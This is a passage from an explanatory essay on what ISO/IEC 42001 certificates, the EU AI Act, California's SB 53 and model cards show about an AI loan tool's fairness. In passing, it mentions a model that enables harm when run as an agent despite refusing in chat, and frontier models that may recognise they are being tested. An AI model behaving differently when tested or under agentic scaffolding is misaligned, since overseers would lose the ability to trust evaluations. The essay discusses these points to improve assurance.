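The earliest certificates predate ISO/IEC 42006, the AI-specific requirements for auditors, which was published in July 2025. AWS announced its certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. Their auditors had ISO/IEC 17021-1 to follow, and perhaps a draft of ISO/IEC 42006. A buyer who relies on an early certificate should therefore check whether a later audit applied the published edition.

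### After the certificate

A certificate normally lasts three years. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*, a page on the software company's certification, lists a period from 30 September 2025 to 29 September 2028. The certifier must carry out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year before the renewal audit, with the first within 12 months of the decision to certify. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole management system, but they always cover changes, complaints, the developer's internal audits and its response to earlier nonconformities.

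Between visits, the developer must tell the certifier without delay about anything that may affect its ability to keep meeting the standard. ISO/IEC 17021-1 gives examples such as new owners, new key managers and major changes to processes, but not new versions of an AI model. If the loan tool's developer retrains the model under its existing procedures, it may have no reason to contact the certifier, and the certificate may stay valid through several versions. That is reasonable for a certificate about management, but it means a valid certificate does not show that any auditor looked at records for version 2.1.

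Outsiders can also prompt an audit. If the bank complains to the certifier about the developer, the certifier must consider whether the developer's management system is working, and may audit the developer at short notice or unannounced. It must suspend the certificate if the management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements.

### What AI developers' certificates cover

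The business software company ServiceNow describes the scope of its certificate unusually clearly, though only in a footnote. The certificate covers only the management system supporting ServiceNow AI, including agents and tools that use the company's own models and other companies' models. It applies to ServiceNow as a producer and provider of AI, not as a customer for other companies' AI. The footnote also cites version 1.0 of the statement of applicability, dated 22 August 2025, which a buyer can request to see which controls ServiceNow left out.

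In the main text of the announcement, ServiceNow goes further, claiming that the certification "validates that ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards" and referring to "certified AI services". ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers not to let their clients imply that a management system certificate covers a product or service. ServiceNow's wording is hard to reconcile with that rule, and the footnote describes more accurately what the auditors assessed.

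Certification of an organisation's management system is often described as if it covered the organisation's products. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, correctly state that the certificate is for the management system of IBM's Granite language models. They later write that it validates that Granite itself "aligns with internationally recognized best practices for safe and responsible AI". Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* also mentions "certified AI services".

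Certificates vary widely in scope. The AWS certificate of 2024 covered four named services, according to Patil in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. Microsoft's page lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, although the company has announced certification for other products too. Anthropic's announcement gives no scope and refers readers to the certificate on its Trust Center. An Anthropic help page lists the certification among the credentials for its commercial products and sends users of its consumer products to another page. The announcement and the help page don't show whether the certificate covers the consumer products or the teams that train the models.

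It can even be unclear whether a company has a certificate. CEPA lists OpenAI as certified, but OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table dated 28 July of the products each audit framework covers, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may have obtained the certificate later or may list it elsewhere. Buyers can check with the certification body, which must normally confirm a certificate's status and scope on request.

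Microsoft says its customers can use its certificate in their own assessments, but still need an assessor to examine their own controls and how they have set up the product. Similarly, the certificate held by the loan tool's developer does not cover the bank's cut-off score or the staff who review rejections.

### From a conforming organisation to a fair tool

If the bank argues that the loan tool is fair enough to use because its developer conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, the argument needs at least seven premises.

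| Premise | Support from the certificate | Other evidence the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate is genuine and in force | Strong, if the certifier confirms it | None |
| The scope includes the loan tool and the team that built it | Strong, if the scope names them | The annex and the statement of applicability |
| The records that auditors did not sample resemble those they did | Some | The size of the sample, and the developer's internal audits |
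| The developer identified the wrongful rejection of women as a risk | Some, because auditors check the risk assessment | The risk assessment itself |
| The developer's limit for that risk is at least as strict as the bank's two percentage points | None | The developer's risk criteria |
| Version 2.1 stayed within the limit when the developer tested it | Little | The test results for version 2.1 |
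| The tool will perform as well on the bank's own applicants | None | A test on the bank's own applications |

The certificate gives the least support to the premises closest to the bank's claim. ERM CVS, a certification body, acknowledges in *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System* that certification does not guarantee specific results from an AI system. It also says certification demonstrates that AI risks, including bias, "are actively assessed and controlled". "Assessed" is fair, but "controlled" suggests more than the standard supports, since ISO/IEC 42001 warns that controls may not have their intended effect.

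ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the management system is effective, which here means whether it achieves the objectives that the developer chose. If the objective is to test every release for bias, a developer that tests every release has achieved it, whatever the tests find.

One certificate can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Suppose a developer that keeps proper test records has an 80 per cent chance of holding a certificate, and one that doesn't has a 10 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio for the claim "this developer keeps proper records" is 8, which raises a prior of 0.5 to about 0.89. Now suppose the chance of holding the certificate is 80 per cent for developers whose tools meet the bank's limit and 60 per cent for those whose tools don't. The ratio for the claim about fairness is only 1.33, which raises the same prior to about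 0.57. These numbers are invented, but the second ratio will be low if careful record-keepers often build tools that miss the bank's limit.

### Process evidence and product evidence

Engineers who work on safety-critical software have argued for decades over what conformity with a standard shows about a system. They distinguish process evidence, which records how people built and checked a system, from product evidence, which records properties of the system itself, such as its failure rate in tests.

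In *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001), John McDermid of the University of York criticised standards that prescribe development techniques according to how dangerous a failure would be. He argued there was little evidence that these techniques produced software as reliable as the standards implied, and he wanted developers to base their safety arguments on evidence about the software itself.

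Adler and Klaes describe much the same gap two decades later. Engineers apply the failure targets in machinery safety standards only to random hardware faults, such as a component wearing out. The standards treat every software fault as systematic, meaning a mistake in the design or code, and prescribe measures against such faults without a metric for how well the measures work. This makes the standards hard to extend to AI, because a committee that wanted new measures for learned models to be as effective as the old ones would have no figure to match.

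Adler and Klaes also use an example from cars to show how a standard's hidden assumptions can fail. ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, did not adequately cover functions that must interpret complicated surroundings. A driver-assistance system can cause an accident by misjudging a situation, even when no part of it has broken. Standards writers had to produce a separate document, ISO/PAS 21448, for such hazards. Before then, a carmaker could have met every requirement of ISO 26262 and still have missed these hazards.

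One remedy is to write the hidden argument down. DO-178C, the main standard for software on commercial aircraft, sets objectives for developers but does not directly explain how meeting them makes the software safe enough to fly. In *Explicate '78* (2015), Michael Holloway of NASA set out the implicit reasoning as an explicit assurance case, in research sponsored by NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration. Critics can then challenge each step and ask whether it holds for software that the standard's writers did not have in mind. Such a case is close to the "theory" that Bloomfield and Rushby want standards bodies to supply.

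Such a case would be harder to write for ISO/IEC 42001, because it would need an explanation of why organisations that set their own risk limits end up with systems that are acceptable to everyone else. Conformity with the standard doesn't guarantee that they will, so the honest top-level claim would be about the organisation's ability to manage risk.

In *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (2013), Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid applied both approaches to the software in an aircraft's wheel braking system. They concluded that the approaches complement each other. A prescriptive standard can specify what evidence developers should produce, and developers can use an assurance argument to explain why that evidence is enough for their system. This seems the right way to treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate too. The bank can include it in its assurance case as evidence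 for a claim about the developer, and support the claims about the tool with tests.

### What process evidence adds

Process evidence can make existing product evidence more credible without adding new test results. In the earlier example, the bank gave an unfair tool a 0.6 chance of coming with a model card that reports no subgroup gap. Suppose auditors confirm that staff keep and report every test run, as the developer's procedures require. The bank might then lower that chance to 0.4. This would raise the likelihood ratio of the card's statement from 1.5 to 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and the posterior probability that the tool is fair from 0.6 to about 0.69.

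This works only if the auditors checked that procedure. The certificate alone doesn't show whether they did, so the bank would have to ask the developer for the relevant part of the audit report.

Audits can also reveal missing work, which test results alone do not show. An auditor who compares the risk assessment with the test records may notice that the developer listed age discrimination as a risk but never tested for it. The developer must then analyse the cause of the nonconformity, and the certifier must verify that the correction works. This could improve later versions of the system as well as the current one.

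Process evidence is also useful when a frontier model may recognise that it is being tested, because auditors who interview staff and read records rely less on the model's behaviour. They do still need the staff to be candid. NTIA found that leading commentary on AI audits favours standards for processes as well as outputs.

A shared standard makes it easier to compare suppliers, since auditors everywhere work from the same requirements. But two certified developers may have different scopes, controls and risk limits. The bank can compare them usefully only if it has both statements of applicability and both sets of risk criteria.

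Buyers who want a certificate for the product itself need a different kind of scheme. ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for bodies that certify products, processes and services. According to ISO, a product certification scheme can use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating the same checks. The scheme would still need its own requirements for the tool, including a limit on unfairness if it certifies fairness.

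### Measuring whether certification works

Patrick Graydon and Holloway questioned the effectiveness of safety standards in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (2015), their report on a workshop on assessing standards for safety-critical software. They argued that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works amounts to an experiment, and an unplanned one if nobody collects the data needed to judge the result.

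The certification announcements from Anthropic, AWS, IBM and ServiceNow give no figures for incidents or errors before and after certification. AWS reports that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings, and IBM reports that its certification process took less than three months and found no nonconformities. Both results concern conformity with requirements. They are also hard to interpret, because a company is less likely to publicise an audit that went badly. Long-term effects have had little time to appear, since AWS's three-year cycle, one of the earliest, does not end until late 2027.

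A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies would be misleading. Careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, in which case certified products would look better even if the audits had no effect. Companies may also learn through certification to record incidents that others overlook, which would make them look worse.

A better study would take companies that all want certification and randomly choose which go first. Researchers would test every company's products at the start and again a year later, before the second group began certification. They would need to use the same independent tests throughout, so that differences in record-keeping could not affect the results.

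Such tests already exist for commercial face recognition software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested its accuracy since 2002, and the published results show differences by race and gender. If these gaps shrank faster among the companies that were certified first, that would be direct evidence that certification improves products. Without such results, a bank using a certificate as evidence of fairness has to guess the likelihood ratio.

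## How laws use documentation and standards as proof of compliance

A law can let a certificate settle a legal question about a tool, even if the certificate shows little about how the tool treats women. A law can also require a developer to write a document, and it can specify what the document must contain and punish false statements in it.

Surveys find sections missing from voluntary model cards, and a legal duty to write a document with set contents addresses that problem. Penalties make lying riskier but do little about weak testing, because a fine would not deter a developer that honestly missed a gap between men and women. The bank in the earlier example used a 0.6 chance that an unfair tool comes with a card reporting no gap. If the threat of a fine cut that chance to 0.5, the likelihood ratio would rise only from 1.5 to 1.8, and the probability that the tool is fair from 0.6 to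 0.64.

A legal presumption, by contrast, adds no evidence but determines what an authority must conclude about a product until someone shows the opposite.

### Technical documentation under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that assess whether people are creditworthy. In the EU, the loan tool's developer would have to write technical documentation before selling the tool, update it as the tool changes, and keep it for ten years. Annex IV of the Act sets the contents, which include:

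- the tool's intended purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones;
- where the training data came from, and how the developer selected and labelled them;
- the testing procedures and the measures of accuracy and possible discrimination, with test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
- why the chosen performance measures suit the system;
- how the developer manages risks;
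- which harmonised standards the developer applied, or how else it met the Act's requirements.

The bank could answer most of its questions about the two-point gap with signed test logs for a named version, but the developer only has to give the file containing them to the authorities. The bank receives "instructions for use", which are roughly a compulsory model card. They must state the tool's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups, a qualifier that gives the developer some room to omit results by sex.

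For lending and most other high-risk uses on the Act's list, the developer also carries out its own conformity assessment, without an outside body. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the tool. This declaration is first-party evidence, even though it looks official. A developer that gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). That fine does not cover a misleading model card written for customers, although other laws may.

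### What a harmonised standard adds

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, it requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure. Developers can follow a harmonised standard, which provides the details, and authorities must then presume that their systems meet the requirements the standard covers.

To give a standard this effect, the European Commission first asks one or more of the recognised European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write it. According to the Commission's answers to common questions about standardisation, its staff then check whether the finished standard accurately reflects the Act. If they approve it, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The staff review the standard itself, and nobody examines any product at this stage.

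The European Commission's request to the standards bodies limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act that are covered by a cited standard, or by the part of it a developer followed. These articles deal with the system itself, including its risks, data, records, human oversight and accuracy. A developer that followed only a standard on record-keeping would have to prove in some other way that its tool is accurate enough. Standards also remain voluntary, so a developer can use its own solution instead and justify it.

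Authorities can rebut the presumption. A national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale, may demand the technical documentation and the data behind a high-risk system. If it finds that the system breaches the Act, it can order the developer to correct or withdraw it, even if the developer fully followed a cited standard. When it reports the breach to the Commission and other countries, it must say whether a shortcoming in the standard caused it. It can also order action against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. A member state or the European Parliament can object to the standard itself, and if the Commission withdraws the reference, every developer that relied on the standard loses the presumption.

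Rebuttal is harder when neither the law nor the standard sets a numerical limit. Suppose an authority tests the loan tool on the bank's applicants and finds a six-point gap in wrongful rejections. Even if the measurement is beyond dispute, the authority must still argue that six points is a breach, because the Act sets no numerical limit on such gaps.

### The European standards in late 2026

So far the Commission has cited only one standard, EN 18286:2026, which sets requirements for AI providers' quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything" and calls it the first standard to support the Act.

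EVS, the Estonian standards body, explains that EN 18286 helps companies mainly with Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. Article 17 is outside the articles listed in the Commission's request, so a developer of a loan tool should check the citing decision to see exactly which duties the presumption of conformity covers. It cannot cover the tool's accuracy or training data. The developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives it no presumption, because the Commission has not cited that standard.

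Standards on the systems themselves are still in preparation. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the European committee, JTC 21, has published 18 documents and has 35 under development. The published documents include a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. A framework for trustworthy AI is still being drafted. The draft risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for national comment in May 2026.

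The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. In the regulation's recitals, the European Union (2026) attributes the delay partly to the slow preparation of standards, and also to delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. Until December 2027, therefore, the Act does not require the loan tool's developer to write technical documentation, though a careful developer may still do so.

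To catch up, the standards bodies shortened their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets them skip the formal vote on a draft if the earlier round of national comments has gone well, and leave those comments for the next version. Developers need guidance soon, but a flaw matters more in a harmonised standard than in an ordinary one, because developers who follow the flawed text are still presumed to comply with the law until somebody rebuts the presumption.

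Outsiders who see drafts can find flaws in standards early. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in how the standards bodies work. During the inquiry, the European Commission pointed to its own review of each finished standard. That review can catch a mismatch with the Act, but if disability groups, for example, never saw the text, the Commission might learn this only after the standard was finished.

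### Documents for general-purpose models

Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet them. The Code asks signatories for two main kinds of document about a model:

| | Model Documentation Form | Safety and Security Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | General-purpose models, with an exception for some open-source ones | The most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk" |
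| Who receives it | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request; companies that build on the model get some of the items | The AI Office |
| Main contents | Size and design, release date, licence, permitted uses, sources of training data, computing power and energy used | The model's behaviour, test results, risk analysis, safeguards, and reports by outside evaluators |
| What the provider must argue | Very little, since most items are facts | Why the remaining risks are acceptable |

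The form resembles the first few sections of a model card, though much of it is not public. The Code requires signatories to check the form's quality, protect it from unintended changes and keep it as evidence of compliance.

The Model Report is closer to an assurance case. It is a different document from the model report that a developer publishes at release, and the public gets at most a summary of it. The provider must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and explain how it decided to go ahead. It must also state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which means naming possible defeaters of its own argument. Reed and colleagues found nothing comparable in the three published reports they examined.

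Signatories also write a framework that describes how they manage systemic risk across models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the part that requires providers to describe who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The study uses ordinary methods of legal interpretation and practice in other safety-critical industries to work out what these roles mean. The need for such a study more than a year after the Code appeared suggests that two providers could interpret this commitment quite differently.

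The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to a request for information.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, doubts that access to documents will be enough. She argues that the Code names the steps providers must report on but mostly lets them decide what is relevant and what counts as an adequate justification, so a provider can comply while disclosing little. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused to answer in tests of dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. That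 choice is cautious, but another developer might count refusals as failures, and a reader who compared the two scores would draw the wrong conclusion about which model was more capable.

She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, and that each provider state its choice and reasons for each one. This would make it easier to see which developer's choices differed from the rest, and it seems to add little work to the documents that providers already have to write. The list would not set a minimum standard for the choices, because she thinks trying to set one would be overly optimistic while the technology moves so fast.

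The Act lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it reserves the presumption of compliance for harmonised standards, and the Commission has cited none for general-purpose models. The AI Office can therefore read a Model Report and decide that its justification is too weak. Martino Lena goes further than the Act in describing the Code as creating a presumption of compliance. The difference may be small in practice if officials mainly check whether signatories kept to the Code.

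### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, also requires developers to publish documents, but it does not presume that a developer complies with the law because it follows any particular standard. The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

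These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards, how they decide whether a model has a dangerous ability, and how they use outside assessors. A company that breaks its published framework violates the law, so the state can enforce commitments that would otherwise be voluntary.

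A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. A system card or model card that contains this information satisfies the requirement. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the omissions and keep the full text for five years.

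SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is at most 0.2 per cent of revenue, far below the EU's 3 per cent. Bad publicity may therefore deter false statements more than the fine does.

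SB 53 does not require an independent audit, so oversight depends heavily on how officials check what companies publish. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The evidence then informs later laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

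The verification side of this approach is less developed than the trust side. The Carnegie report urges California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It is also unsettled how detailed the frameworks should be. Officials can check a promise to run a named test before each release by looking for a record of the test, but they have no record against which to check a promise to "test appropriately." Some contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state's emergency services office, which receives incident reports under the law. The report's criticism of weak verification is more credible because an industry seeking lighter rules would be unlikely to ask for stronger checks.

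### A model card rule for clinical software

The United States had a model card requirement in health care but has decided to abolish it. ONC, the health department's technology office, certifies software for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to department figures in Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, certified products supported care at more than 96 per cent of hospitals.

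From January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to show users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the change, these included who paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, and how well it performed in validation. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

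In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop both duties. It argued in the Federal Register (2025) that most clinicians lack the time or training to use the information, and that no public evidence showed that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened any of it. ONC had once predicted that better sepsis models alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now found no research showing that the disclosures had helped hospitals choose better AI. Software makers complained that competitors outside the certification scheme had no such duties. ONC also wanted to encourage innovation and comply with a presidential order to remove barriers to AI.

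The California Department of Justice (2026) answered each of these points. When the state's attorney general questioned hospitals about bias in their software, many replied that they relied on the vendor's word that a tool was fair and could not see how it worked. In a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, about 90 per cent of the over 150 respondents rated transparency as important. Federal law also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race or sex, which is harder without the cards. California argued that if clinicians found the cards difficult to use, ONC should improve them.

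California also cited a 2019 study of software that chose patients for extra care. The software used patients' past or expected costs as a stand-in for medical need. It underestimated how ill Black patients were because they had less access to care and so cost less. The bank's first sub-claim, on the predicted outcome, is meant to rule out this kind of fault. A card that plainly stated "this tool predicts costs" would have given a hospital a reason to ask questions, even if no doctor read it while treating patients.

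Neither side had good evidence about the cards' effects. Hospitals rarely publish their purchasing discussions, so there would probably be no public evidence even if they had used the cards. The duty was also less than a year old when ONC proposed to end it. On the other side, a survey of people who value transparency doesn't show that any hospital rejected a bad tool because of a card. ONC could have asked a sample of hospitals for records of which disclosures their purchasing committees had read and what they then decided.

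ONC adopted the proposal on 26 October 2026, with effect from 28 December. It removed 14 of the scheme's 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 it had originally planned, but still dropped the model card and risk management duties, as Pennic (2026) reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The expected savings of $1.55 billion are for the whole rule, not just the removal of model cards. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, welcomed many of the changes.

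ONC argued that algorithm safety belongs under the Food and Drug Administration and the federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic replies that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review, and that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the requirement. Hospitals can still demand the 31 items in their contracts, but a small hospital has much less power over a software company than a federal rule had.

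### When legal proof and factual proof come apart

A presumption lets a system count as compliant without anyone showing that it is safe or fair, which is an obvious objection to it. Defenders usually reply that it only shifts the burden of proof, since the developer need not prove compliance again from first principles but anyone with contrary evidence can still rebut the presumption.

That reply correctly describes the law, but its practical force depends on how often authorities inspect. Suppose 1,000 tools follow a cited standard and 100 of them breach the Act anyway. If authorities inspect 5 per cent of the tools each year and spot the breach in half the faulty ones they inspect, they will catch two or three. A tool picked at random at the start of the year has a 90 per cent chance of complying. If it gets through the year without a successful challenge, that chance rises only to about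 90.2 per cent, so with so few inspections, an unrebutted presumption is almost no evidence that a tool complies.

Who carries the burden of proof also matters. An authority can demand test logs and data, so it is reasonable to require it to show a breach. A rejected loan applicant can ask the bank to explain the tool's role in the decision and can complain to the authority, but has no right to the developer's technical documentation. It is therefore close to impossible for an applicant to show unfairness alone.

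Records from actual use are often the best way to challenge what a developer has documented. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62 per cent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them. Some of the difference may be intentional, if the software refers doubtful cases to people. The comparison was possible only because officials recorded both decisions, and the public learned of it only after a campaign group sued for the records.

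The bank can keep the two kinds of proof separate by writing two claims. The first is that the tool meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality. Once a cited standard covers those requirements, the developer's conformity with it can support this claim, and the bank can record the possibility of rebuttal as a defeater. The second claim is about wrongful rejections. No presumption supports it, and it still needs a test on the bank's own applicants.

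## When documents describe different systems, versions or dates

Even a test on the bank's own applicants describes only the tool as the bank had set it up that day. Other documents in the bank's file describe other things, and they can all be accurate without together forming an argument about the tool in use.

Suppose that the loan tool's developer did not train its model from scratch. It took a general-purpose language model from another company and fine-tuned it, which means training it further, on loan applications. By November 2026 the bank's file might look like this:

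| Document | What it describes | Version and settings | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's card | The general-purpose language model | Version 3.0, before fine-tuning | January 2026 |
| Loan tool's model card | The fine-tuned model | Version 2.1, cut-off score of 600 | April 2026 |
| Loan tool's system card | The product as the developer sells it | Version 2.1, standard settings | May 2026 |
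| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The developer's management system | No product version | September 2025 |
| Laboratory's test report | The tool as the bank had set it up | Version 2.1, cut-off score of 620 | 14 July 2026 |
| *No document* | *The tool the bank now uses* | *Version 2.2, cut-off score of 650* | *November 2026* |

The laboratory's report comes closest to the bank's claim, but since July the developer has released a new version and the bank has raised its cut-off. Each of the five documents supports a different claim, so if the bank cites them all under the goal "the tool treats men and women fairly", it will look as if they all support the same one.

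A simple precaution is to state the subject, version, settings and date in every measured claim. Any mismatch between documents then appears as an assumption that someone has to defend, such as "the change from version 2.1 to 2.2 did not widen the gap in wrongful rejections".

### Four abstraction errors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, calls this kind of mistake an abstraction error. An auditor makes this error when they examine one part of a company's work, or a simplified version of it, and treat the finding as enough to judge the whole. The paper describes four ways this happens.

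Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible system and assuming the others resemble it. A frontier developer also has research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An audit could correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled and still miss a riskier tool that only staff use.

In configuration drift, the model stays the same but the settings around it change. The company might relax a filter, connect a new tool, or send some requests to a different model at busy times. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) compared 15 services that host the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that their settings varied. At 11 of them the model reasoned before answering on at least 99 per cent of calls, at three it never did, and at one it did so on 38 per cent. A test score from one of these services may therefore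 not hold at another.

Non-compositional safety and security means that safe parts can form an unsafe whole. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, a model refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat but still enables harm when software lets it carry out a long chain of actions. Fairness can fail in the same way. Suppose the loan tool applies a credit check and an income check, and each one, tested alone, wrongly rejects 5 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women. If the two checks wrongly reject the same men but different women, the tool wrongly rejects 5 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women. The product then has a gap of five percentage points that neither test report would show.

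Boundary mismatch is a security error. A company may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring while leaving exposed the computers that store its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor approved. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

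They conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis. This makes sense for claims about a company's overall risk, but not for the bank's claim about a single tool, because evidence has to be about the same thing as the claim it supports.

### What gets lost along the supply chain

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so test results in the base model's card describe a model that the bank doesn't run. A known weakness in the base model is still a reason to test the loan tool for the same weakness, but the bank also has to repeat the tests on which the base model did well.

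Documentation also tends to get shorter when developers derive one model from another. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which ones were derived from others. On average, a derived model's card was about half as long as its parent's, a drop of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30 per cent of derived models had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". Length is a crude measure, since a good short card might link to the parent's card instead of repeating it. But automatically generated text is less likely to explain why the developer fine-tuned the model or what went wrong in testing.

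Restrictions on use can disappear too. In about 15 per cent of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the two models had different licences, and most of the changes were from restrictive to permissive. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires developers to pass its terms on with any derived model, but developers who replaced it most often chose licences without these conditions. A bank that read only the last card in the chain could unknowingly break the terms of an earlier model's licence.

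Laufer and colleagues found 146 models derived from one IBM Granite model over five generations. Outside developers made many of them, and IBM's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no assurance about what those developers did.

Sometimes a buyer can't find a card for the base model. The company Writer has not named a base model for its Palmyra X5. Parikh compared the answers of 94 models and found that Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. This gives a buyer who wants to know about training data a reason to ask Writer about Qwen, but it doesn't prove that one model comes from the other, particularly since Palmyra X5 seems to receive hidden instructions with each question, which could affect its answers.

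The bank is the integrator, the last party in the chain, and connects the tool to its own forms, cut-off and staff. Only the bank's own tests cover this complete system, but they can't recover what earlier developers left out, such as which applicants were in the training data or which problems the base model's makers knowingly accepted. The bank therefore needs the upstream documents as well as its own tests, and if those documents are missing, its assurance case should list that as a defeater.

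### Tying a report to a model

A cryptographic hash, the kind of checksum that can seal a set of test results, can also identify a model more reliably than a version number does:

1. The laboratory computes a hash of the file of weights and of each file of settings, including instructions, filters and the cut-off score.
2. It writes the hashes into its test report and signs the report.
3. The bank computes the hashes of the files it runs and compares them with those in the report.

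If the hashes match, the bank is running the files that the laboratory tested. If they differ, the bank learns that something changed but not whether the change matters, because correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions alters a hash as completely as retraining the model does. Separate hashes for the weights and each settings file at least show which of them changed.

People who download open models can already do much of this. Hugging Face keeps successive versions of a model's files and gives each one an identifier that a tester can quote. One of the machine-readable fields next to the card links a fine-tuned model to its parent by name but not by version, so it doesn't show whether the developer started from the parent before or after a correction.

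Fully machine-readable cards, which remain mostly a proposal, would let software compare the version in a card with the version in use and warn the bank when they differ. *Blueprints of Trust* observes that system cards still rely heavily on text written for people. It suggests giving each safety hazard a permanent identifier, like those security researchers give to software flaws, so a later card could state which hazards the developer had fixed.

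### Tang's objection and the answers to it

Customers can't compare hashes for a hosted model because they never have the files. Audrey Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, argues that this undermines the way frontier developers publish evidence. A developer may invite outside auditors and release a system card, but outsiders can't confirm that the record of the tests is complete or that the tested system is the one they are using, since the model behind a name like "Model 4.5" might change from one day to the next.

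Tang contrasts this with proprietary operating systems and states that they normally have reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. That is too generous, since outsiders can't rebuild a system whose source code is secret. But two people who install an operating system can at least check that they received the same files, which two users of a hosted model can't do.

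Tang proposes three steps:

1. The developer includes a hash in the name of each model version it deploys, and runs the model in a way that lets others replay its outputs exactly.
2. The tests for the system card run inside a trusted execution environment, which keeps a complete and unalterable record. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes such an environment as an isolated part of a computer that protects data and code even if an attacker controls the operating system.
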